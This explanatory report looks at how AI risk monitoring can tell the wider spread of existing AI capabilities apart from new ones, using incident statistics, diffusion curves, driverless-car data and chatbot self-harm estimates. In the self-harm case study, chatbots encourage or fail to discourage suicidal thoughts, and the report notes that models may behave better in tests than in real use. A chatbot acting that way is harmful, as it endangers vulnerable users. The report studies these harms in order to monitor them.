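# Telling the spread of existing AI capabilities apart from new ones in risk monitoring

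## Diffusion, new capability and the arithmetic of rising harm

Risk monitoring for artificial intelligence (AI) means tracking the harm that AI systems cause, or help people to cause, and working out why the amount changes. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers all do some of this. Much of their data comes from incident databases, which are public collections of AI harms that editors compile mostly from news stories. One of them, the AI Incident Database, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025.

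If such a database lists 100 cases of some harm in one year and 300 in the next, the increase could have several causes. More people may be using AI for the same purposes as before. AI systems may be able to do something that none could do a year earlier. Someone may have found a way to get more out of a model that has been available for years. Or journalists may have started covering the subject while the harm barely changed.

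The right response to a rise in harm from AI depends on its cause. If wider use explains the rise, limits on access or on how companies deploy their products could help. If AI has gained a dangerous ability, regulators should act before the next model comes out. A regulator who mistakes wider use for a new ability could spend years testing unreleased models while products already on sale cause the damage.

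### What counts as new

A capability is something an AI system can do when someone tries competently to make it do so. The capability frontier is the most that any existing AI system can do on a given date. In translation, for example, the frontier today is the hardest text that any system can translate well, whether or not the public has access to that system.

Diffusion is the spread of an existing ability to more users, uses, products or models, as when a letting agent starts putting tenants' letters through an app that her neighbour has used for two years. A new capability is an ability that no AI system had before, however anyone prompted or equipped it. An example would be the first system to interpret live speech in a language that no earlier system could handle. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or more computing time. For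 example, an old model that handles a tenancy agreement badly may handle it well once somebody gives it a legal glossary and tells it to check its draft.

The word "new" causes confusion because it often means new to a particular person. A letting agent may use AI to read letters this week that she could not read last week, even though the frontier of AI capability has not moved. Much of the alarm about what AI "now allows" people to do concerns this kind of change, which is diffusion rather than new capability. Diffusion may still matter enormously, because harm depends on how many people can do something as well as on whether anyone can.

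Elicitation blurs the line between diffusion and new capability because nobody observes the frontier directly. Testers see only what a model did with the prompts and tools they tried, and a failure may reflect a poor attempt. A better method makes the measured frontier jump even though the model is the same. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, describe how much the tools and methods used with a model can matter. Engineers can connect it to search tools, combine the results of several attempts or rewrite the user's question, and the combined system may manage tasks that the bare model could not do at all. Software that gives a model tools, splits up its task and checks its output is called a scaffold.

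Developers can also train methods of this sort into the model itself. Users found that language models reasoned better when a prompt told them to write out the intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Schiestle and Imbrie trace a path from this technique to o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason in steps without the prompt. Anyone who compared o1 with its predecessors using prompts that didn't ask for intermediate steps could have mistaken some old ability for new. An evaluator can check for this by testing the older model with the newer methods.

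### Three factors behind a count

A raw count of incidents mixes three quantities, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, both point out. Both groups borrow from epidemiology, where officials have long had to judge whether a disease is spreading from case counts that depend on how many people took a test. In the form of an equation:

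reported incidents = reporting rate × exposure × harm per use

The reporting rate is the share of harmful events that are counted. Exposure is the amount of use or contact in which the harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Harm per use is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. The equation is true by definition, so any error must come from the analyst's estimates.

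Reports of a hypothetical chatbot harm rise from 100 in one year to 300 in the next. In the first year, people hold one million relevant conversations, one in every thousand ends in harm, and 10% of the resulting 1,000 harmful events are recorded in the database. In the second year, people hold two million, the rate of harm rises to 1.25 per thousand, and 12% of the resulting 2,500 harmful events are recorded.

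| Factor | Year 1 | Year 2 | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Share of rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate | 10% | 12% | 1.2 | 0.182 | 17% |
| Exposure (conversations) | 1 million | 2 million | 2 | 0.693 | 63% |
| Harm per use (per 1,000) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.223 | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 300 | 3 | 1.099 | 100% |

The logarithms are there because the factors multiply, and simple subtraction gives no stable answer to how much each one contributed. If exposure alone had doubled, reports would have gone from 100 to 200, a gain of 100. But if the other two factors had changed first, reports would already have stood at 150, and the doubling would have added 150. Changing each factor on its own yields gains of 20, 100 and 25, which leaves 55 of the 200 extra reports unassigned. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

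ln 3 = ln 1.2 + ln 2 + ln 1.25

Dividing the logarithm of each factor by the logarithm of the whole rise gives a share that does not depend on the order in which the factors are considered. Exposure accounts for about 63% of this rise, harm per use for 20% and reporting for 17%. The harm itself rose by a factor of 2.5, somewhat less than the headline tripling, because reporting also increased.

These shares are sensitive to errors in the exposure estimate. If people really held 2.5 million conversations in the second year, harm per use did not rise, and exposure's share is 83%. An error of that size would not be unusual, because companies seldom publish how much people use their products for any particular purpose. Mengesha and colleagues therefore rank direct measurement first, then estimates that combine partial sources, then expert judgement, and they advise giving no answer when the plausible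 range spans more than two orders of magnitude. As a rule of thumb, they treat a trend as meaningful only if it is at least as large as the uncertainty around it. By that rule, an analyst can conclude very little from a 1.25-fold rise in harm per use if either year's figure could be off by a factor of two.

Comparing two periods removes some errors. If a database catches a tenth of all cases in both years, that fraction cancels from the ratio, so the analyst doesn't need to know it. But the reporting rate tends to change when a subject becomes fashionable. Abraham and colleagues try to correct for this with data on how often people search for the topic on Google, and they also adjust for the delay between an event and its report. They found such statistical corrections inadequate on their own for judging risk, and propose that panels of experts use the statistics to make the final call.

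Mengesha and colleagues use estimates of exposure and harm per use to classify harms by whether each estimate is rising or falling. A harm is "escalating" if harm per use is rising and exposure is not falling, as in the example above. It is "mitigating" if exposure is rising while harm per use is falling, which can happen even as the total number of victims rises. When exposure is falling, a harm is "concentrating" if the remaining use is becoming more dangerous and "receding" if it is not.

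### Why the factors do not name the cause

Exposure and harm per use do not correspond to diffusion and new capability respectively, and better data would not change that.

Harm per use can rise while every model's abilities stay the same. A company may loosen a filter that blocked dangerous answers, fraudsters may make up a larger share of a product's users, or the mix of users may shift towards people who are easier to hurt. Suppose a chatbot harms one in 100,000 ordinary users and ten in 100,000 vulnerable ones, and these rates stay constant. If vulnerable people make up 5% of users, the average is 1.45 per 100,000. If their share grows to 9%, the average rises to 1.81. This 1.25-fold increase is as large as the one in the worked example, and it comes entirely from the change in who uses the product.

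Exposure doesn't isolate diffusion either. People take up a tool because it has become able to do something they want, so a new capability may first appear as growth in users. In the worked example, the 63% attributed to exposure could result from a breakthrough. A better model might even lower harm per use, by making fewer mistakes in each conversation, while attracting so many users that total harm rises. An analyst would then be wrong to take the fall in harm per use as proof that there was no new capability. The calculation also doesn't measure elicitation separately, since a clever prompt that circulates among criminals could raise harm per use, exposure, or both.

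The method also fails for a harm that has never occurred before, because no growth factor can be calculated from a first-period count of zero. This is the case where a new capability would be most worrying. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their approach will not identify emergent harm mechanisms. They also report trouble with deliberate harms. Exposure is reasonably easy to define when risk builds up through ordinary use, but attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attempts mostly go unrecorded.

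The decomposition is still worth doing. It can rule out the most careless interpretation of a rising count, and it shows investigators where to look next.

### The S-shaped curve

Economists have studied how technologies spread since well before anyone worried about AI, and their standard example is corn. Hybrid corn is seed that breeders produce by crossing specially selected inbred lines. Iowa's farmers planted it on 6% of their corn acreage in 1935 and on 90% in 1940. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the same kind of curve to the figures for 31 American states, and it fitted very well. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up until about the halfway point, then slows as it nears its final level. The formula is the logistic function:

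P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the percentage of acreage under hybrid seed at time t. K is the ceiling, the level at which adoption finally settles. The coefficient b sets the speed, and a places the curve earlier or later in time. The growth of P at any moment is then

b × P × (1 − P/K)

so it depends both on how far adoption has already come and on how much room remains. Iowa's figures imply a b of about 1. In Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, a value of 1 means that an area needs four years to go from 12% to 88%.

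*Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) explains why adoption takes this shape with a model in which firms imitate one another, tested on twelve innovations in four industries. The more firms have adopted an innovation, the more likely each remaining firm is to adopt it. Adoption is therefore slow at first, when there are few firms to copy, and slows again once few firms are left to do the copying. Contagion follows the same mathematics, which under simple assumptions yields the logistic curve. The process can also be slow overall. Metcalfe reports in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* that it took five to ten years on average for half the firms in an industry to begin using an important innovation.

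The early part of this curve is the most likely to mislead someone monitoring a count of harms. In a hypothetical case, an AI tool has a million potential users, spreads as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa, and has one harmful event a year for every 10,000 users. The tool, its safeguards and its mix of users all stay the same.

| Year | Share of potential users | Expected harmful events | Added since previous year | Growth factor |
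|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 11.9 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 26.9% | 26.9 | 15.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 50.0% | 50.0 | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 73.1% | 73.1 | 23.1 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 88.1% | 88.1 | 15.0 | 1.2 |

Almost no cases appear in the first two years. Then there are dozens, and each year up to the fifth adds more than the year before. The tool has had the same ability since year 0, but the harm was too rare to notice while few people used it. To anyone following the news, it would look as though the tool had gained a new ability around year 3.

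The growth factor in the last column offers a partial defence, because it falls from the very beginning even while the yearly additions grow. A logistic curve rises fastest in percentage terms when it is smallest, so on a logarithmic scale it never bends upward. If a count doubles one year and quadruples the next, a fixed ability spreading along one such curve is not enough to explain it, and something else has probably changed. That might be a new capability, but it might equally be more reporting, heavier use by each person or a larger pool of potential users. With only a handful of cases a year, chance alone can produce almost any growth factor.

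Nobody can reliably estimate the ceiling from early data either. While adoption is low, logistic growth is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so curves that level off at 10% and at 100% can fit the first few points equally well. Griliches worked mostly with cases where he could already see the ceiling, and he discarded observations below 5% of it because they were liable to very large percentage errors. Anyone monitoring an emerging harm has to rely on those early observations. *The Diffusion of Innovations*, a methodological paper from 1982, argues that routinely assuming a logistic curve can itself lead to large biases in the results.

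### How many use it, and how much

Exposure depends on how many people use a technology, which economists call the extensive margin, and how much each of them uses it, which they call the intensive margin. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) illustrates this with credit cards. A country's card payments per person equal the share of people who have a card multiplied by the average number of payments per cardholder. Similarly, conversations with a chatbot might double because it has 1.25 times as many users, each holding 1.6 times as many conversations. If the company published only its number of users, outsiders would see less than a third of that growth, measured in logarithms as before.

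The number of people or firms using a technology can grow years before they use it fully. Griliches notes that almost no Iowa farmer planted all his corn acreage with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. Metcalfe reports that more than 70% of the 30 American railroads Mansfield studied took over eight years to replace steam with diesel completely. However, Mansfield found in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that firms that start using a technique late tend to substitute it for older methods faster than the pioneers did. If AI follows that pattern, exposure could keep climbing steeply after the number of new users has begun to flatten.

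Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, conclude that S-curves suit measures that count only adopters but poorly describe those that include how heavily people use a technology. Comin and Mestieri found that the logistic curve failed to give a good fit in 53% of 3,921 cases, each covering one technology in one country. The most common reason was a ceiling that kept rising, as it did for cars and personal computers. The share of people who own a computer cannot pass 100%, but the number of computers per person has no such limit, and neither does the number of questions a person can put to a chatbot in a day. Harm that rises with intensity of use may therefore keep growing long after nearly everyone has adopted a technology, even if its capabilities do not change.

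### When the technology changes as it spreads

The example of the unchanging tool is deliberately artificial, since real technologies improve while they spread, and AI models do so faster than most. Comin and Hobijn distinguish a new version of an old technology, such as a better tractor, from a radically new one, such as the first tractor. Adoption figures usually count all versions of the tractor together.

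Even hybrid corn changed as it spread. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes Griliches's account that hybrid seed was clearly superior from the start and farmers took time to learn this. He argues that in 1936 it had no clear economic advantage over ordinary seed. In his view, early buyers responded to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose head had founded the largest hybrid seed company. Droughts in 1934 and 1936 then made one variety's resistance evident, and better varieties sustained adoption. The disagreement is about profit more than yield, since hybrids outyielded ordinary corn in nearly all of the 166 comparisons that Sutch tabulates. But he is surely right that the seed kept changing. When growers in central Iowa planted 41 varieties introduced between 1934 and 1989 side by side, yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels per acre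 with each later year of introduction.

So the textbook example of diffusion partly reflects improvements in the technology, yet the curve still fitted very well. A good fit is therefore no evidence that ability stayed constant. Metcalfe points out more generally that the shape of a diffusion curve does not show the process underneath, since improvements change the ceiling and the speed along the way, and diffusion itself prompts improvements. Models can allow for some of this. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, let the technology and the ceiling vary and let farmers abandon the technology. Her model matched the spread of semi-dwarf wheat in the United States better than the fixed logistic did, because it used information about the wheat. The equivalent for AI is evidence about what the models can do, which no series of incident counts contains.

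Hybrid corn also shows how asking "new to whom?" can change the reading of an adoption curve. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama reached that level only after 1948. Hybrid corn was, in Griliches's phrase, "an invention of a method of inventing", and breeders had to develop suitable strains for each region separately. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so the delay until then came from a lack of suitable seed rather than slow diffusion among farmers.

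## Driverless cars and chatbots: counting harm against use

The AI Index, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), takes its figures on harm mainly from the AI Incident Database. Recorded incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, increases of 56% and 55%.

The 2023 incident count has risen since it was first published. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put it at 123. A year later, Reuel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, reported 233 incidents for 2024, a rise of 56.4%. That implies 149 for 2023, so the database had gained about 26 cases from that year. The first published counts for the two years give growth of 89%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 for 2025, and late additions will probably raise that number too.

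Researchers also disagree about what the rise means. Reuel attributes the increase in 2024 to wider use of AI and greater public awareness. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, take the same three totals as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make it safe. The totals can't show which explanation is right, because they depend on how much people use AI, how much harm each use causes, and how much of that harm is reported. Some researchers have therefore tried to divide harm by use, and they have better data for cars than for chatbots.

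### How cases reach the databases

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) recounts that Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, modelling it on aviation, where reporting accidents has helped make flying safer. Members of the public send in material, and human editors decide what qualifies. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most of these contributors send in articles they happen to read. With so few of them, a change in one person's circumstances, such as a new job, could affect the yearly total.

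The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. It takes clusters of articles from a news platform, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards that could plausibly lead to harm, and irrelevant stories. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database did in all of 2025. Some of these are duplicates, because the software may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events, and the press can return to one event for years. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends.

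The two projects also count slightly different things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, whereas the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. It lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. In practice, an entry in the AI Incident Database may describe a single death or hundreds of cases.

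Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a case must pass to be recorded. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record of it and get that record to a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. The shares of cases that survive each stage multiply, so small changes at every stage can add up to a large change in the total. If each share rose by 7.6%, the number of recorded cases would rise by 55%, as much as it did between 2024 and 2025, even with no increase in harm.

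Dramatic events with vocal, English-speaking victims pass these stages most easily. A shocking reply from an American chatbot that spreads on social media will probably be recorded, while a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country may do more damage and go unrecorded.

### Driverless cars

California requires every company that tests driverless cars on its public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. These reports gave Abraham and colleagues better data against which to check a news-based count. They collected 75 driverless-car incidents from the AI Incident Database, dating from July 2014 to February 2025, and compared those from January 2019 onwards with the state's collision records.

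The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. This difference matters because the two series barely rose and fell together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so either series accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch, because the best correlation at any delay of up to six months was 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

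Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, which run from no recorded cases through rapid expansion to rare cases under good control. They did this once with the news data and once with the state's. The results agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

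kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would achieve.

This test is slightly biased against the news data. In 46 of the 85 months the database had no incidents, which put those months in the phase for no recorded cases. The state's data never enter that phase, because companies reported at least one collision every month, so the two could not agree in those months. In the other 39 months they agreed about a third of the time, which is still poor, though better than the roughly one fifth expected by chance. The percentages are also less reliable than their decimal places suggest, because the stated dates span 74 months, not 85.

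A more basic reason for caution is that the state's records count a collision that scrapes a bumper the same as one that seriously injures someone, while journalists mostly care about the injury. The comparison therefore shows that news reports are a bad guide to how often driverless cars crash, though they may be a better guide to how often the cars have serious crashes.

The mileage records make it possible to calculate incidents per mile for the 48 months from December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents stayed almost flat, with a slope of −0.007 a month, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues take this to suggest that more driving, rather than worse driving, accounts for the incidents.

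However, the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had never changed, a trend at least this steep would still appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.065 to +0.019 a month, so the data are compatible with the cars becoming much safer per mile or slightly more dangerous.

This rate also appears to use the news-based incidents, since the paper calls California's cases "collisions". If so, the calculation divides an unreliable measure of crashes by a reliable mileage total. It may also include some incidents from other states, while the mileage covers only California. Dividing California's collisions by California's miles would avoid both problems.

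To try out the expert judgement they recommend, Abraham and colleagues also read the reports as a panel might. They set aside Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, and looked only at California. Three dates stood out: Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, had its first incident in February 2016, and its rival Cruise appeared in the reports in June 2022 and left the market after an accident in October 2023. These dates mark real changes in how much driverless driving took place. But the reasoning assumes that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, so that risk depends on miles driven. This is plausible for a firm that regulators can shut down, but a monitor would want to find out whether harm per mile rose, and this method assumes that it did not.

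### Chatbots and self-harm

Chatbot companies don't file an equivalent of a mileage report, so Mengesha and colleagues had to make an estimate from incomplete published data. Their method begins with a "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For chatbots and self-harm, they considered conversations in which people in the United States seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations included an AI system encouraging such thoughts or acts, or failing to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

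The wording of the question affects what it can measure. A question about completed suicides among teenagers would be closer to what people fear, but it would find very few cases. A question about chatbot responses gives larger numbers, but it also counts many conversations after which nobody came to harm.

Mengesha and colleagues first searched the incident databases. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. When a language model estimated how many instances of harm each entry covered, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters. A company's decision to publish a statistic therefore helped produce an apparent rise of several thousandfold.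 In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles left only one case in 2024 and three in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues sensibly used the databases only to set a minimum.

They then estimated how many Americans used a chatbot each week. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, of whom about 18% were in the United States, and it received about 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots. Multiplying 140 million by 0.18 and dividing by 0.75 gives 34 million. The same method gives 243 million for December 2025, when ChatGPT's share of traffic was nearer 60%.

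OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 51,000 out of 34 million people would have such conversations each week. The full-year totals would be about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

OpenAI had also tested how its models responded to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these results, Mengesha and colleagues inferred that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025. The share dropped to 20% in August and September, after OpenAI released a new model, and to 8% from October, after an update. Multiplying month by month gives about 2.4 million harmful responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

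| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The paper inverts the division in the last ratio, printing it as 3/1.7 = 0.55. Harm per use fell by about 44% while total harm grew by two thirds. On these figures, wider use accounts for more than the whole increase, since harm would have tripled if the chatbots had not improved.

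This is a "mitigating" harm because exposure is rising while harm per use is falling. Mengesha and colleagues assign a different response to each of their four classes.

| Class | Exposure | Harm per use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation, more monitoring and perhaps regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Continued monitoring, in case safeguards fail |
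| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for the people still affected |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Possibly nothing further |

The size of a harm does not determine whether it is mitigating or escalating. If either trend is too small or too uncertain, the harm is unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues got this result when they tried the method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

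To see how much errors could change the self-harm result, they assigned each estimate an uncertainty factor. The factor was 2 for the two harm totals, meaning a 95% chance that the true value lies between half the estimate and double it, and 1.5 for the two exposure totals. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each draw. The result was mitigating in 58.6% of draws, unclassifiable in 31.6% and escalating in 9.8%, so about six in seven of the classifiable draws were mitigating.

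These probabilities are only as reliable as the uncertainty factors, which are rough judgements. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm from exposure. It therefore overstates the uncertainty in this respect, because an error in the number of users would largely cancel out of the real ratio but not the simulated one.

The estimate applies ChatGPT's figures to the whole market, but harm per use would have fallen even if rival products had not improved. If ChatGPT had 65% of the relevant conversations in 2025 and 60% of its rivals' responses were still harmful, the average across all products would be 43%, or about 5.1 million harmful responses, and harm per use would have fallen by 29%. This average may hide large differences between products, though. Most of the widely reported deaths involve teenagers, who are especially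 drawn to apps with chatbot characters. Companies design these characters to be engaging and agreeable, and ChatGPT's figures may not represent them well.

A more serious weakness is that the whole improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models. OpenAI tested difficult conversations, so the 60% figure is probably too high for ordinary ones. This would barely affect the trend if the overstatement were the same in both years, but the trend would be wrong if the models improved more in tests than in use. That could easily happen, because models can behave worse as a conversation gets longer and some users may have stayed with older models. If the true share had remained at 60%, harmful responses would have reached 7.2 million in 2025.

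The yearly totals also don't show how harm changed within 2025. The method implies about 130,000 harmful responses in January 2024, with 34 million weekly users and a harmful share of 60%, and about the same number in December 2025, with 243 million users and a share of 8%. The monthly figure climbed above 600,000 in July 2025, then fell sharply as OpenAI changed its models. Total harm grew from 2024 to 2025, but if the inputs are right, it was falling fast by the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a single period.

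### Incidents and use across the industry

Insurers would like a figure for AI comparable to road deaths per mile. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to approximate one for the most advanced AI systems. They built an index of incidents from four sources: the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and two sets of safety disclosures, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Their second index measured usage by combining the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models. They counted business spending double because the other measures mostly reflect consumers.

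With 2023 set to 1, the incident index reached 3.8 in 2025 and the usage index reached 19.3. Incidents grew roughly 100% a year while usage grew roughly 350%, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% over the two years.

Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation leaving out each series in turn, then each pair. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. In the exception, they dropped both the news incidents and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' disclosures, and the incident index rose to 146. They attribute this to gaps in the companies' data for 2023, and they are probably right. But every version with a falling ratio includes news reports or lawsuits, and leaving out one series does not correct a bias in those that remain. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press covers a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which alone would make the ratio fall.

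They also compared harm with use at a single company, OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation actions and the reports it received or made about harmful content grew 5.1-fold, while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. The ratio of these actions and reports to messages therefore fell by about 12%, compared with an average fall of 56% a year for the combined index. Even this figure is hard to interpret, because a company that looks harder for violations will find more of them, so the true rate may have fallen further.

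Trout and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They have only three yearly data points. Their incident index combines harms that happened, attempts that companies blocked and allegations in lawsuits, and they doubt that it measures any one thing well. The claim that usage is growing faster than recorded incidents seems safe, but the 80% figure seems unreliable.

Chatbot use has no obvious equivalent of miles driven. The amount of text that models process has risen sharply, partly because newer models reason at length before they answer and because Google adds AI to its search results. Neither change means that people rely on AI more in situations where it could hurt them. The choice of unit can also determine whether harm appears to rise or fall. Some of the people whose suicides made the news had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. If the danger builds up over a long relationship,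 harm per message could fall while harm per user rises.

A count of incidents also weights them all equally. Trout and colleagues point out that a typical case in 2022 was an airline's chatbot inventing a refund policy, while by 2025 families were suing over deaths. They worry that the worst losses are growing even as incidents become rarer relative to use.

### Why a rate misses a new kind of harm

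Each of these calculations requires someone to name the harmful event before counting begins, so monitoring based on them won't pick up a kind of harm that nobody has described. Systems for classifying incidents have the same difficulty. Sidhu and colleagues observe that if incidents were classified using a list of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other".

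A new danger may also fall inside an existing category and be hidden by the average. Suppose that in 2025 chatbots had developed a far more effective way of talking people into self-harm, and used it in 10,000 of the 12 million relevant conversations. Harmful responses would have risen from 4 million to 4.01 million, and the rate from 33.3% to 33.4%. The harm would still have counted as mitigating. Nobody could have noticed the change, because the true total might have been anywhere between 2 million and 8 million.

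The rates of very rare harms are also hard to estimate. If an event has never occurred in n independent uses, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/n. Twelve million conversations without a disaster would therefore be compatible with one disaster in every 4 million, or three a year at the same level of use. A regulator might be able to wait for better data on a harm that kills one person, but not on one that could kill thousands, because the first case would come too late. News-based records add a further delay, which averaged 170 days for the driverless-car incidents.

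A crash rate does not show what happened in each crash. In October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless cars struck a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet, an accident that ended the company's business. A crash count would record this as one collision among others that month. The report of the accident showed that a driverless car could hit someone and then keep moving, which was far more important than any change in the number of crashes. News databases are poor at measuring how often things go wrong, but they can record the first known case of a new kind of failure. A single report still cannot show whether the system had recently changed or had always been liable to fail in this way. Finding out requires testing the system itself, preferably alongside its earlier versions.

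## Deepfakes: an old technique in more hands

A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to do or say something they never did. Many of the tools for making deepfakes are on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and GitHub records when each project began. Analysts can therefore check whether a tool existed before the rise in incidents that people blame on it.

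### From specialist work to one click

An anonymous Reddit user popularised AI face-swapping in late 2017, and the word "deepfake" comes from that user's account name. Anyone could try the early software, but they first had to gather many pictures of a face and train a model on them. Lawmakers and platforms soon reacted. Abraham and colleagues list a Texas law on election deepfakes from September 2019 and a Facebook ban from January 2020.

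A free program called Roop removed most of the work of making a deepfake. It needs one picture of the face and no model training. Its developer created the project on 28 May 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, and called it "one-click", although the instructions warn that installing it takes technical skill. FaceFusion, a similar program, dates from August 2023. Ecosyste.ms also records that by July 2024 its developers offered a Windows installer that took minutes, for people who disliked typing commands.

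Voice cloning followed a similar path. An early free tool, Real-Time-Voice-Cloning, came out in 2019, but users had to install and run the code themselves. By early 2023, websites such as ElevenLabs let customers upload a recording and type what the cloned voice should say.

Software that "undresses" people was easy to use almost from the start. DeepNude, an app released in June 2019 and withdrawn by its makers within days, turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Many people who want such images still rely on somebody else's skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where some users request fakes and others make them.

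| Ability | Available to the public by | Easy for beginners by |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping a face in a video | 2017 | 2023–24 |
| Cloning a voice | 2019 | 2023 |
| "Undressing" a photograph | 2019 | 2019 as an app, 2025 on the social network X |

### Finding the date of a change

Changepoint detection is a statistical method for finding when the typical level of a series of numbers changed. A computer tries different ways of cutting the series into stretches, each with its own average. Extra cuts always improve the fit, so the analyst sets a penalty, and the computer makes a cut only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty.

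If the monthly counts are 1, 2, 1, 2, 6, 7, 6, 7, their average is 4 and their squared distances from it add up to 52. Cutting the series in the middle gives two halves that average 1.5 and 6.5, and the squared distances from those averages add up to only 2. The cut improves the fit by 50, which is more than the penalty of 3, so the computer keeps it. Another cut could improve the fit by at most 2, which is less than the penalty, so the computer stops there.

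The method can mislead when a harm spreads gradually. With the same penalty, it would divide the counts 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 into three steps, even though they rise steadily.

Abraham and colleagues applied changepoint detection to 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, dating from March 2017 to September 2025. They first tried to remove the effects of publicity and exposure. Their statistical model predicts each month's incidents from Google searches for "deepfake", a smooth trend over time and an index of how widely people have the tools. They then looked for breaks in the difference between what happened and what the model predicted:

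adjusted level = ln(observed incidents) − ln(predicted incidents)

The prediction already includes an accelerating trend, so the adjusted level measures departures from that trend, not the risk itself.

The main analysis found a lasting shift in March 2022. Over the 43 months from then to the end of the data, the adjusted level averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean. Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged only in 2023, so Abraham and colleagues conclude that the risk changed a year before the change was visible in the counts.

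The date is less secure than the shift. With a lower penalty, the computer divided the same period differently:

| Period | Incidents per month | Adjusted level (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 – September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 – December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 – January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February 2025 – September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

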